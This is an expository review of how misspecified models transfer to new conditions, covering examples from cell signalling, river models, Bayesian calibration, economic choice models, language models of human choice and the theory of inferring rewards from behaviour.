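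A test on computer code gave similar but less uniform results. Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java programs, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions of the networks agreed with the originals less often on the new languages. Agreement fell most on words that had appeared earlier in the same program, which the network has to copy exactly. When the researchers simplified one component that seemed to do this copying, agreement on these words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But agreement was not noticeably lower on Java programs with deeper nesting than those in training. The researchers suggest that in real code, unlike in artificial sequences, the next bracket can often be predicted from nearby text, so a simplified network can still match the original.

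## Whether more varied data repairs a wrong model

Fitting a misspecified model to many conditions at once can produce compromise parameter values that predict worse than values fitted to fewer conditions. When the model is well specified, fitting to many conditions solves the problem of best-fit values changing with the conditions in the data.

### Local values and compromise values

A straight line fitted to the parabola y = x² has a slope of 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, and 5 for inputs between 2 and 3. If half the data come from each range, the best line has a slope of 3 and an intercept of −1.17, and it fits each range worse than the line fitted to that range alone.

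| Range of x in the data | Typical error, x from 0 to 1 | Typical error, x from 2 to 3 | Error at x = 1.5 | Error at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.07 | 4.16 | 0.92 | 12.17 |
| 2 to 3 | 4.16 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 2.17 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.08 | 5.17 |

In each range, the compromise line's typical error is about eight times that of the line fitted there, but only a seventh of that of the line fitted to the other range. At x = 4, outside both ranges, the line fitted to the nearer range has less than half the compromise line's error. A local value is therefore better for someone who knows which of the old conditions the new ones resemble. Without that knowledge, the compromise is safer, because the wrong local value adds far more error than the right one removes.

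### Five experiments to fix 48 parameters

The compromise can be much worse in a complicated model. The cell-signalling model of Brown and colleagues predicted new experiments correctly, although its reaction rates were uncertain by factors of up to a million. Apgar and colleagues later looked for experiments that would measure the rates better. From more than 160,000 simulated candidates, they picked five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. Each experiment alone would leave different combinations of parameters undetermined.

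That calculation assumed the model was correct. White and colleagues asked what would happen if it wasn't, using a more detailed model as a stand-in for the real cell. The original model treats each enzyme reaction as a single step. The detailed one adds the stage when the enzyme and its target are bound together, and has 70 parameters. They fitted the detailed model to simulated data from the original experiments, so that the two models gave matching results there. They also chose its rates so that the single-step approximation should be wrong by at most 10% for any one reaction. Then they used it to simulate the five new experiments, added noise, and fitted the original 48-parameter model to the results.

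There were 7,000 data points, so if the approximation had been harmless, the sum of squared errors (in units of the noise variance) would have been about 7,000. It was usually above 100,000 and never below 96,000. White and colleagues summarise such a misfit by

f = √(χ²/(M − N) − 1),

where χ² is the sum of squared errors, M the number of data points and N the number of parameters. This f estimates how large the model's own error is compared with the measurement noise. Here it was 3.7, which made the total error 3.8 times as large as the noise alone.

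The fit still determined the rates to within about 40%, down from a factor of a million. But the simulated measurements of each protein's activity were accurate to within 10%, and the model's error raised that uncertainty to nearly 40%, so a band of one standard deviation on either side of a prediction covers almost every possible level of activity. White and colleagues concluded that the model had completely lost its predictive power.

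This conclusion may be too strong. It rests on the assumption that the model's errors are random noise, but they followed clear patterns over time, and the researchers thought a better description of them might rescue some of the predictions. The misfit does not depend on that assumption. They also repeated the test with many other settings of the detailed model that agreed with the original experiments, and the misfit was always about as large.

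### Why the omitted details began to matter

A model can safely leave out a detail only while the data are insensitive to it. According to White and colleagues, leaving out a combination of parameters typically adds about λ to the sum of squared errors, where λ is the sensitivity of the predictions to that combination. The added error is negligible compared with the noise if λ is well below 1.

Apgar and colleagues chose their experiments to raise the smallest λ in the 48-parameter model. The same experiments also raised the λ of details that this model left out. In the detailed model, about 60 parameter combinations now had a λ above 1, and the 48-parameter model could not reproduce all their effects. It failed even on the data used to fit it, so the problem was not overfitting.

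The same thing will probably happen with other sloppy models, since they rarely have a clear gap between the details that matter and those that don't. Experiments that determine a model's last few parameters will therefore tend to make some omitted detail matter too.

### Radiation and DNA repair

White and colleagues found the same problem in real data on how mouse intestinal cells survive radiation. Their six-parameter model of DNA repair fitted 19 existing experiments reasonably well and explained why survival depended on whether a large dose came before or after a small one. They estimated f at 0.76, with a standard error of 0.41, so the model's error was probably smaller than the noise.

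The researchers searched 21,870 possible experiments by computer for ones that would measure the parameters better. They carried out nine of them and repeated seven to confirm the results. With all 35 experiments, f rose to 2.0, with a standard error of 0.33, and the refitted model no longer predicted the effect of the order of the doses.

This is only one small model, but the evidence is more direct than in the simulation, because a specific prediction that the model had got right became wrong. The model has a single typical repair time, but the researchers suggest that DNA repair happens at several speeds. A short repair time suited the first experiments, which had short gaps between doses, but the overall repair time is longer. The first value was therefore local, though useful for explaining the experiments that produced it.

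### Rivers that had been through a drought

Hydrologists often assume that a river model will cope with a dry future once its calibration data include a severe drought. To test this, Trotter, Saft and colleagues calibrated five conventional models in 155 catchments in the Australian state of Victoria, first on the years before the Millennium Drought of 1997–2009 and then with the drought included. In *"Naïve" inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient* (2021), they compared how well the two versions of each model reproduced the drought. This was an easy test for the second version, which had already been calibrated on the drought.

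Including the drought hardly helped, even though it made up 29% of the calibration data on average. The researchers scored the models by the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. The median score rose by only 0.012 on average, which closed 1.9% of the gap between the models calibrated before the drought and those calibrated on the drought alone. No model closed more than 14.5% of its gap, and the models still overestimated the flow. For the years after the drought, including the drought closed 3.2% of the gap on average, and two of the five models did not improve at all.

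The models could do better in the drought, since they did when calibrated on the drought alone. One of two possible reasons Trotter and colleagues give for the single calibration's failure to achieve this is that it may have given the dry years too little weight. If so, weighting wet and dry periods equally should help. Fowler and colleagues found that the same model could often handle both climates with different parameters, which supports this explanation.

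Alternatively, no single set of parameter values may suit both periods. In about two-thirds of the catchments, the relationship between rainfall and river flow changed during the drought, and half of those had not recovered a decade later. A model with fixed parameters may be unable to describe a catchment both before and after such a change. Trotter and colleagues think hydrologists will probably need models with a different structure, for example with parameters that can change over time.

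Later evidence also points to the structure of the models as a source of error. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) introduces a new process-based model and tests it on Australian rivers, among others. In dry years, the conventional models typically predicted 1.5 to 2.5 times the observed flow. Where rivers sometimes ran dry, those models underestimated the share of days without flow by 24 to 43 percentage points, while the new model underestimated it by five.

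Varied data can greatly help a model that is flexible enough to use them. Conventional river models get much worse when hydrologists calibrate them on many catchments together, because the fitted parameters are a compromise between catchments. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained one neural network on 531 catchments, and it predicted flow better than conventional models calibrated separately for each catchment. The network also received data on each catchment's permanent characteristics, so it could learn different behaviour for different catchments.

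### Modelling the error

Another response is to keep the wrong model and add a term for its error. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed an influential version of this. In its simplest form,

reality(x) = model(x, θ) + δ(x),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ(x) is the model discrepancy at input x. They represented δ by a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, usually smooth ones. The data then determine θ and δ together.

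Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014) studied a simple machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). In a talk, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, O’Hagan (2015) gave the best-fit values of β without a discrepancy term. They were 0.605 for efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 between 2 and 6.

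Adding δ made the estimate of β much less certain, but the estimate still missed the true value. Predictions for efforts within the range of the data were accurate and improved with more data. More data from the same range did not improve predictions beyond x = 4, where the data stopped. This is because, for any β, there is a curve δ that makes the sum of the model's output and δ match reality exactly. The data can determine this sum where there are observations, but not how to divide it between the model and δ, or the value of δ elsewhere.

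Prior knowledge about friction can be enough to separate β from the discrepancy, δ. When the researchers specified that δ starts at zero with a slope of zero and then falls as effort increases, they recovered the true β. Extrapolation also requires knowledge of δ outside the data, which O'Hagan called "seriously challenging" to get.

Even knowing the true β would not be enough to extrapolate. At x = 6 the machine produces 3.0 units of work, but the uncorrected model predicts 3.9 with the true value of 0.65 and 3.4 with the best-fit value of 0.565. The best-fit value is the better choice for prediction here because it includes some of the effect of friction, although neither value works at much higher efforts.

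Newer methods replace detailed knowledge of the model's error with simpler assumptions. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, assume by default that the error at the true parameter values averages zero over the training range. In one simulation with a true parameter value of 2.5, their estimates were typically off by 0.01, compared with 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. Their predictions outside the training data were also closer to the truth than those of a standard best fit. They also report accurate predictions for mirrors used in chip-making, at temperatures far above those in the data.

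The default assumption happens to be exactly true in that simulation. It is false for the simple machine, where friction always lowers the output, and using it there would give a β of about 0.57. In another simulation, Li and Xiong found that their method was not very sensitive to a wrong assumption, but users still have to decide whether such an assumption is reasonable for their own system.

This is particularly hard with people. In *Transformed Gaussian Processes for Characterizing a Model's Discrepancy*, Nioche, Tanskanen and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to a model of how people value risky rewards, and noted that prior information about the discrepancy is very rarely available. They fitted the model first, then estimated its error. This can show researchers where the model fails in the data they have and may help them improve it, but it does not tell them how people will behave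 outside those data.

### Several models and a useful warning

White and colleagues recommend using a hierarchy of models instead of fitting one model to everything. A reduced model with 18 parameters is enough for the original cell experiments, and the data determine all 18. The five new experiments need about 60 parameters. A researcher can use the small model for conditions like the original ones and a larger model elsewhere. As with local values, this depends on knowing which conditions the new case resembles.

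Researchers can also choose data that determine only the parameter combinations needed for a particular prediction, as *An information-matching approach to optimal experimental design and active learning* (Kurniawan et al., 2024) proposes. The other combinations can remain uncertain, so irrelevant details are less likely to affect the fit. But the method uses the model to identify the combinations it needs, so it may miss a detail that the model omits. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes a similar point about a standard way of designing experiments, which uses the model both to choose the data and to interpret them.

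A bad joint fit is a useful warning that a model is wrong. The 48-parameter model looked adequate until White and colleagues fitted it to the five new experiments, and the measurements it fitted worst could have helped a biologist find what was missing. Invariant prediction, which rejects relations that change between environments, uses varied data in a similar way. Varied data are therefore worth collecting even when they make a wrong model fit worse. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) recommends diverse experiments on people partly because data chosen to suit an overly narrow model may be of little use for fitting a better one later.

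## Whether simple models of choice carry over to new choices

Economists know that their standard models of choice are wrong, but often defend them by arguing that people act as if the models were true. A study of how people value lotteries gives this defence some support. Two simple models predicted the answers of new groups of people more reliably than two flexible machine-learning methods did, although the flexible methods were more accurate within a single group.

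### Putting a price on a lottery

Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, reports the study, joint work with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang. In the experiments, people named their certainty equivalent for a lottery with two possible prizes, which is the sure amount of money they would value as much as the lottery. The researchers collected answers from 44 groups of people, or subject pools, in 14 earlier papers, with 72 to 8,906 answers per pool.

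The first simple model is expected utility. For gains, it assumes that a person values a prize of z dollars at z^a, averages the values of a lottery's prizes weighted by their probabilities, and considers the lottery worth the sure amount with the same value. The parameter a measures the person's attitude to risk, and they dislike risk if a is below 1. For example, if a person says that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3, then a is 0.576, because 0.5 × 10^0.576 equals 3^0.576.

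Expected utility is wrong in well-known ways. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight, for example, which helps explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The second model, cumulative prospect theory, allows for this by replacing the probability p of the larger prize with a weight

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If δ is 1 and γ is 0.6, a 1% chance counts as about 6%. The model has separate curves for gains and losses, so it has four parameters in all.

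The flexible methods make no assumptions about how people think. A random forest sorts lotteries into groups using many series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the larger prize exceeds $20, and averages people's answers in each group. Kernel regression predicts each answer from people's answers to similar lotteries. When the researchers tested all four methods on held-back answers from the same pool, each flexible method beat both simple models in 38 of the 44 pools. The margins were modest, with prospect theory's error on average 6% larger than the random forest's and expected utility's 21% larger.

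### Moving to another group

The researchers then fitted each model to one pool and used it to predict another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools. Some pools are hard for any model to predict because their members give very different answers to the same question. To allow for this, the researchers calculated

normalised transfer error = (error on the new pool after fitting to the old one) / (lowest error of any of the models when fitted to the new pool itself).

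A value of 1 means that the error after the move was the same as that of the best refitted model, and a value of 2 means that it was twice as large. Wu now calls this quantity the "transfer shortfall".

| Model | Average error within a pool (random forest = 1) | Normalised transfer error | Transferred error divided by the same model's error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
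| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |
| Random forest | 1 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |

The ranges cover the middle 90% of the pairs and also serve as forecasts for a pool nobody has studied yet. Suppose a 45th pool differs from the others only by chance. The 45 pools would form 1,980 pairs, and the researchers already have 1,892 of these, or 95.6%. They proved that the error in moving from a random old pool to the new one has at least an 86% chance (90% of 95.6%) of falling within the range. An earlier version of the proof guaranteed only 81% for the same ranges.

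All four ranges start near 1, so any of the models can transfer well if the two pools are similar. The random forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs. But prospect theory was rarely much worse, while the random forest's error was sometimes many times as large, and in one case 32.8 times.

Expected utility was the least accurate of the four within a pool, but it had the lowest upper limit on normalised transfer error. It also gained the least from refitting, and refitting typically made little difference even when the new pool was very different. This is good evidence against the strongest sceptical view, because the best-fit value of a model known to be wrong was often nearly as useful in another pool as a value fitted to that pool.

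The guarantee depends on the new pool being like the old ones, but it may differ because researchers do not choose their subjects at random. The comparison between models depends less on that similarity. At every percentile from the median upwards, prospect theory's worst-case error stayed below the random forest's, however different the researchers allowed the new pool to be from the old ones. Training the random forest on three pools instead of one improved it and narrowed the gap without closing it.

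### New people and new lotteries

Flexible methods can learn quirks that do not carry over. If people in one pool liked prizes containing the digit 8, a random forest could learn this and apply it to people who did not care about the digit. If this happened often, it would explain the results, but a further test suggests that it is not the main reason.

Thirty of the pools came from one study of 30 countries. People in 29 of the countries valued the same 28 lotteries, and people in the other valued 24 of those. When the researchers transferred models only between these countries, the simple and flexible models had practically the same ranges of error. If the flexible models had been learning patterns peculiar to each country, they should have done badly here too.

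The researchers then divided the same answers by lottery instead of by country. They fitted each model to everyone's answers about one lottery and predicted the answers about another. The simple models outperformed the flexible ones by an even wider margin than in the original comparison.

An example based on one of Wu's shows why. Suppose expected utility and a simple decision tree are both fitted to a single observation, that people in one pool value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. People in a second pool value the same lottery at $4. Both models predict $3, so both are wrong by $1. People in a third pool face a new lottery, which pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, and they value it at $11. With a still at 0.576, expected utility predicts $10.87. The tree was fitted to only one answer, so it predicts $3 again, which is less than the smallest prize.

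So the simple models' advantage comes from how they connect one lottery to another. This helps under covariate shift, when the lotteries change, but not when the lotteries stay the same and the people change. In that case, a random forest can memorise the average answer to each lottery, which transfers to new people about as well as a fitted attitude to risk. The line fitted to a parabola failed under covariate shift because its shape was wrong outside the data. Expected utility also has the wrong shape, but it is close enough over the range of lotteries that experimenters use.

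An analyst can partly predict when the flexible methods will fail. In three pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these pools, the random forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times when they were trained on other pools. The analyst can check whether the prizes vary in the training pool before anyone in the new pool has made a choice. From this the analyst can tell which model to prefer, but not how large that model's error will be.

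### Choices picked to break a model

Prospect theory's good fit within a pool is weak evidence that it describes people correctly, because its four parameters let it fit many patterns. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure of this flexibility, based on how well a model fits randomly generated behaviour. A model that can fit anything scores 0, and one that does no better than a simple baseline scores 1. Prospect theory scores 0.28 for two-prize lotteries, so its success with new lotteries is more informative than its success with old ones.

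How well a model predicts new choices depends on how those choices are selected. Liang and Fudenberg studied a model of how people play a game for the first time, in which each player assumes that the opponent will choose at random and responds with the best move against that. The model predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. They then trained an algorithm to find games where the model would fail, and recruited people to play them. The model predicted these players' choices badly, although the choices followed consistent patterns that another model could explain.

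The original games had apparently been easy cases. The same could be true of the lotteries in the 44 pools, since experimenters tend to reuse similar designs. But a wrong model can also be improved after such a failure. In related work, the two researchers looked at games where a machine-learning algorithm predicted play correctly and the simple model did not, and noticed that the players were avoiding risk. With risk aversion added, the model predicted the old games as well as the algorithm did, and it also predicted other games well.

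### Forecasting a new railway

Policies often create options that people have never had before. In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues used a multinomial logit model to forecast how many commuters would take BART, a new railway in the San Francisco Bay Area. They fitted the model to a survey of commuters carried out before BART opened. Like the Boltzmann-rational model, it makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to exp(V), but here V is a weighted sum of the option's features, such as its cost and travel time. The team estimated the weights from choices between cars and buses, but could apply them to a train journey once they knew its cost and travel time.

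The model was known to be wrong, because it assumes that adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Suppose two-thirds of commuters drive and one-third take the bus, and a second, identical bus service opens. Under the model, the odds of driving against taking the first bus stay at two to one, and the second bus is as popular as the first. The model therefore predicts that only half of commuters will drive, although the second bus gives drivers no new reason to switch.

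The forecast for BART was still very accurate. The model predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use it, and 6.2% did, whereas the official forecast had been 15%. The model's other forecasts were less accurate. It predicted that 55.8% would drive alone and 14.9% would take the bus, but 59.9% drove alone and 12.2% took the bus. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden acknowledged that the team had been lucky to come so close, given the forecast's margin of error.

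This was a favourable case for a wrong model. Although the train was new to the commuters, they were used to waiting and paying fares. The railway probably did not change how much they disliked either, so it was not the kind of change the Lucas critique is about.

Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used a similar idea in 2006 to study a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. They fitted a model of parents' decisions without using data on families who received the payments. They could do this because a child who goes to school gives up wages, so parents' responses to different wages show how they might respond to a subsidy. The model's predictions broadly followed the effects measured in a randomised experiment. Liang also cites work on such payments by Gechter and colleagues, who found that economic models gave better policy recommendations in new contexts than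 flexible algorithms did.

### Learning rates that do not carry over

These successes concern the average behaviour of groups. Psychologists often want to use a fitted parameter to measure one person, and the evidence for that use is less encouraging.

A common model of learning assumes that people keep an estimate of how rewarding each option is and update it after every outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate).

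The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. After ten more outcomes, an estimate's weight falls to 35% if α is 0.1 and to 0.1% if α is 0.5.

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein and colleagues asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted models of this type to each task. They found no evidence that people with a high learning rate α in one task tended to have a high one in the others, as they would if α were a stable trait. In some cases, learning rates rose with age in one task and fell with age in another. The parameter for how randomly people choose carried over between tasks, but less well than the precision of the estimates would have allowed.

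One likely reason is that the best learning rate depends on the task. It makes sense to learn slowly and average over many outcomes if the better option never changes, but to learn fast if it switches often. A person who adapts will therefore have different learning rates in different tasks, even if nothing about them has changed. The fitted value is an effective parameter that reflects both the person and the task. It can describe behaviour in one task well, but a psychologist who uses it to predict behaviour in another may be relying mostly on information about the first task.

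### A language model of human choices

Some researchers now hope to replace such models with a single flexible model trained on many kinds of choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1, a large language model made by Meta, on 160 psychology experiments described in words. The data included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people did, so lower scores are better. The cognitive models in the comparison, including a version of prospect theory, are ones that psychologists had developed for particular experiments.

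| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The third test is the most relevant to fitted parameters. In the familiar version, people repeatedly chose between two options with unknown rewards, and the new version added a third. The cognitive model did only slightly better than guessing evenly among the three options, which would score 1.10. Centaur did far better, although its training data included similar tasks with more than three options.

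This seems to conflict with the lottery results, where flexible methods transferred worse. But the random forest was trained on only one group's answers, while Centaur started from a model trained on a huge amount of text and was then fine-tuned on 160 experiments. The variety of its training data probably helped, as it did for the neural network trained on hundreds of river catchments.

Centaur's success in a completely new domain, logical reasoning, is less clear. It scored better than Llama, but the questions came from a law school entrance test that normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment also offered five, giving each answer equal probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

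Critics also doubt that Centaur predicts choices for the right reasons. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. If Centaur had been using the instructions, its predictions should have changed completely, but on some tasks it still predicted the original participants' choices better than the cognitive models did. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat earlier ones. Predictions based on such patterns can be accurate across many experiments but fail when new instructions change what people do.

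*Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour* (2026) combines a flexible model with a simple theory. The model, trained on tables of data, describes each decision, and a single rule, estimated from the choices of 800 people, turns these descriptions into utilities. To test the rule, the study left out one type of decision and predicted it for different people. It concludes that the same rule, once estimated, works across types of decision, but does not claim that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

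### Describing a person in a few numbers

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) returns to models with only a few parameters, but uses a language model to work out what the parameters imply. It describes a person by a "type vector", a list of scores such as 2 out of 5 for altruism and 4 out of 5 for risk aversion. GPT-4.1 receives this description and the rules of a game, and chooses an action. Fitting the model to a person means finding the scores that bring GPT-4.1's choices closest to that person's.

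The researchers used records of people playing ten roles in classic economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger. For each person who had played at least five roles, they fitted the scores to all but one game and predicted the person's choice in that game. For comparison, they trained a standard machine-learning model on how other people had played the omitted game.

The type vectors' average error was 1.11 times that of the machine-learning model, which, unlike the type vectors, had data on how people played the missing game. Using a randomly selected person's choice as the prediction gave an error 1.43 times the machine-learning model's. Relative to that baseline, the type vectors achieved about three-quarters of the machine-learning model's improvement.

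This is some of the most direct evidence that a few fitted numbers can predict a person's behaviour in a new setting. The result somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers chose the number of traits for each game after seeing which gave the lowest error. GPT-4.1's training data probably also included discussion of these games, since economists have written about them for decades. For 448 of the 1,734 people, even the type vector that best fitted all their games missed their choices by an average of more than 10% of the range of possible actions.

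The scores may not measure the traits they are named after either. The researchers repeated the fitting with irrelevant traits, such as a liking for the colour orange or the amount of milk a person takes in coffee. Even one of these improved the fit considerably, because varying its score changed the language model's behaviour and so gave the researchers more patterns to match. Adding more irrelevant traits helped little, and sets of two or more economic traits fitted better. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against taking a good fit as proof of what motivates people. Three of them have a financial interest in the company that supplied the data.

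### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have begun to fit utilities to language models' own choices too. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes, drawn from a list of 500. They gave each outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

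where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, if the gap equals the square root in the denominator, the model chooses A 84% of the time. More capable language models made more consistent choices, and a single set of utilities described them better.

Those utilities came from artificial questions with two possible answers, so they might not predict anything else. To test this, the researchers also asked open-ended questions and checked whether the answers matched the utilities. The larger models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities had some predictive value for a new kind of question, but predictions of single decisions would often be wrong. Answering a question about an outcome is also different from acting to bring it about.

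*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences and its tendency to make mistakes from its choices in one game, then tests how well those estimates predict its choices in another. In these games, players' interests partly conflict. The paper compares its predictions with those of a forecaster who knows the preferences the language model is supposed to have and assumes that it acts on them perfectly.

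The transferred values usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a forecaster who assumes perfect play, with two modest exceptions. In most cases they also assigned better probabilities to the possible actions, though this is an easier test because that forecaster is heavily penalised for every mistake. How well the values transferred depended on the language model and on the game used for fitting. Values fitted to a game about a shared risk of loss were particularly useful for predicting the other games. But values fitted to a game about a shared resource were worse than the assumption of perfect play at predicting the results of a public goods game, where players contribute to a common fund.

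## How errors in a model of behaviour pass into inferred preferences

Researchers infer a person's reward function, instead of just copying their behaviour, because the reward function may still describe the person when the surroundings change. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems about how errors in the behavioural model affect the inferred reward, and these theorems seem at first to conflict.

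### Telling wants from mistakes

A learner might try to avoid such errors by inferring the behavioural model and the reward together. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that a learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations.

Suppose someone loses at chess every evening. They may want to win but play badly, or they may want to lose and play skilfully to that end. They may also want to make the moves they make, or want nothing and move out of habit. Each explanation combines a reward with a way of acting on it, and all of them can predict the same moves. We could not tell which is right even if we knew what the person would do in every position.

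Preferring simple explanations doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the way of acting on it. Any correct explanation contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so a few more lines of code can turn it into one in which the person wants to do whatever they do. That explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest correct one. The intuitive explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which moves are mistakes.

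Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the result concerns a learner that infers both the reward and the behavioural model from a single stream of data. Extra assumptions can help, such as that people usually succeed at easy tasks, but they have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour and will be imperfect too. It therefore matters how much an imperfect behavioural model distorts the inferred reward.

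### A small error in the worst place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in a model of a person's behaviour affect the reward function inferred by maximum likelihood. They described the person by a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true policy and the assumed one. They measured the error in the inferred reward function by the squared distance between its parameters θ and the true ones.

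Their negative theorem covers continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It takes any set of observed actions, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small. Within that limit there is always a possible true policy for which the inferred θ is badly wrong. The error can be at least half the largest distance between any two candidate values. (The paper states a stronger bound, which cannot hold if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.)

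In the proof, the person differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. In one of the paper's examples, actions range from 0 to 1, and people with a higher θ prefer higher actions. If the learner sees a single action very close to 1, the Boltzmann-rational model implies that θ is close to 1. But suppose people with a θ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the observed one. The true θ is then probably near 0.

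The quirk barely changes the policy as a whole if the interval is narrow enough. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person chooses an action inside it about six times in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.01.

The theorem is a weak reason for pessimism. The learner in this example goes wrong only because the data consist of an action that the person hardly ever takes. Hong and colleagues required every observed action to be the most likely one under the true policy, but with continuous actions this only means that the probability density peaks there, and a very narrow peak can contain almost no probability. Typical data from the same person would lead the learner to a θ near 0.

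### When small errors stay small

The positive theorem in the same paper limits the error for typical data:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies.

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the curve of the logarithm of an action's probability against θ to bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c.

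Hong and colleagues explain the idea with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, increasing the reward for chocolate should never make them prefer vanilla. More generally, once an action starts becoming less likely as θ rises, it must not become more likely again. Strong log-concavity also requires the curve to bend sharply enough.

With plenty of data, the learner picks the θ with the lowest average loss under the assumed model. No model can have a lower loss than the true policy, so moving from the true θ to the inferred one can reduce the loss by at most the divergence. Strong log-concavity implies that if the two values are a distance d apart, their losses differ by at least cd²/2. So d² is at most 2/c times the divergence, which is the bound. This argument requires strong log-concavity only for the assumed model, where researchers can check it, although Hong and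 colleagues also impose it on the true policy.

For example, suppose someone chooses between two drinks whose utilities differ by 1. They follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that one time in ten they are distracted and pick at random. They then choose the better drink 70.8% of the time instead of 73.1%, and the fitted utility difference is 0.89. The divergence is 0.0013. If the researcher knows the difference lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound on the error is 0.16, compared with an actual error of 0.11.

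The bound is much less useful if the researcher knows only that the difference is between −6 and 6. Then c falls to 0.0025 and the bound rises to 1.04, which is more than the difference itself. This happens because at −6 or 6 the person almost always makes the same choice, so a large change in utility hardly alters their behaviour.

Strong log-concavity can also fail in simple problems. In one of the paper's examples, a person stands in the middle of a 3×3 grid, and going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who goes up could therefore have a θ near 0 or near 10, and a tiny error in the behavioural model can determine which of these the learner infers.

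Hong and colleagues also bounded the divergence for two particular biases: wrong beliefs about what actions will do, and short-sightedness. They describe short-sightedness by a discount rate γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it arrives one step later. If the person's rate is γ and the model assumes γ′, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

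Suppose there are five actions, the largest reward is 3, and the model uses a discount factor of 0.98 when the true one is 0.97. The bound on the divergence is then 500. If someone always takes the same action and the model gives all five equal probability, the divergence is only 1.6. The formula therefore guarantees almost nothing for patient people, and the case for optimism rests on experiments.

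### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues first simulated people crossing an 8×4 grid to reach a goal worth 3. On the way, the people could stop at a safer waypoint worth 1 or fall into lava worth nothing, and 30% of the time they slipped and moved in a different direction from the one they chose. The learning algorithm was given the whole reward function except the goal's value, which it inferred using 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. It modelled the people's behaviour as near-optimal, but they either underestimated the risk of slipping or were too short-sighted.

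In all three layouts tested, small divergences led to small errors in the goal's value, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. In one layout, the same overconfidence about slipping distorted the reward more than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the error better than the size of the bias did.

The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to use the craft's movement to infer which of 32 possible horizontal positions the pad was in. With 10,000 observations in each of ten data sets, the pattern was the same for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power and for those who were still learning the game.

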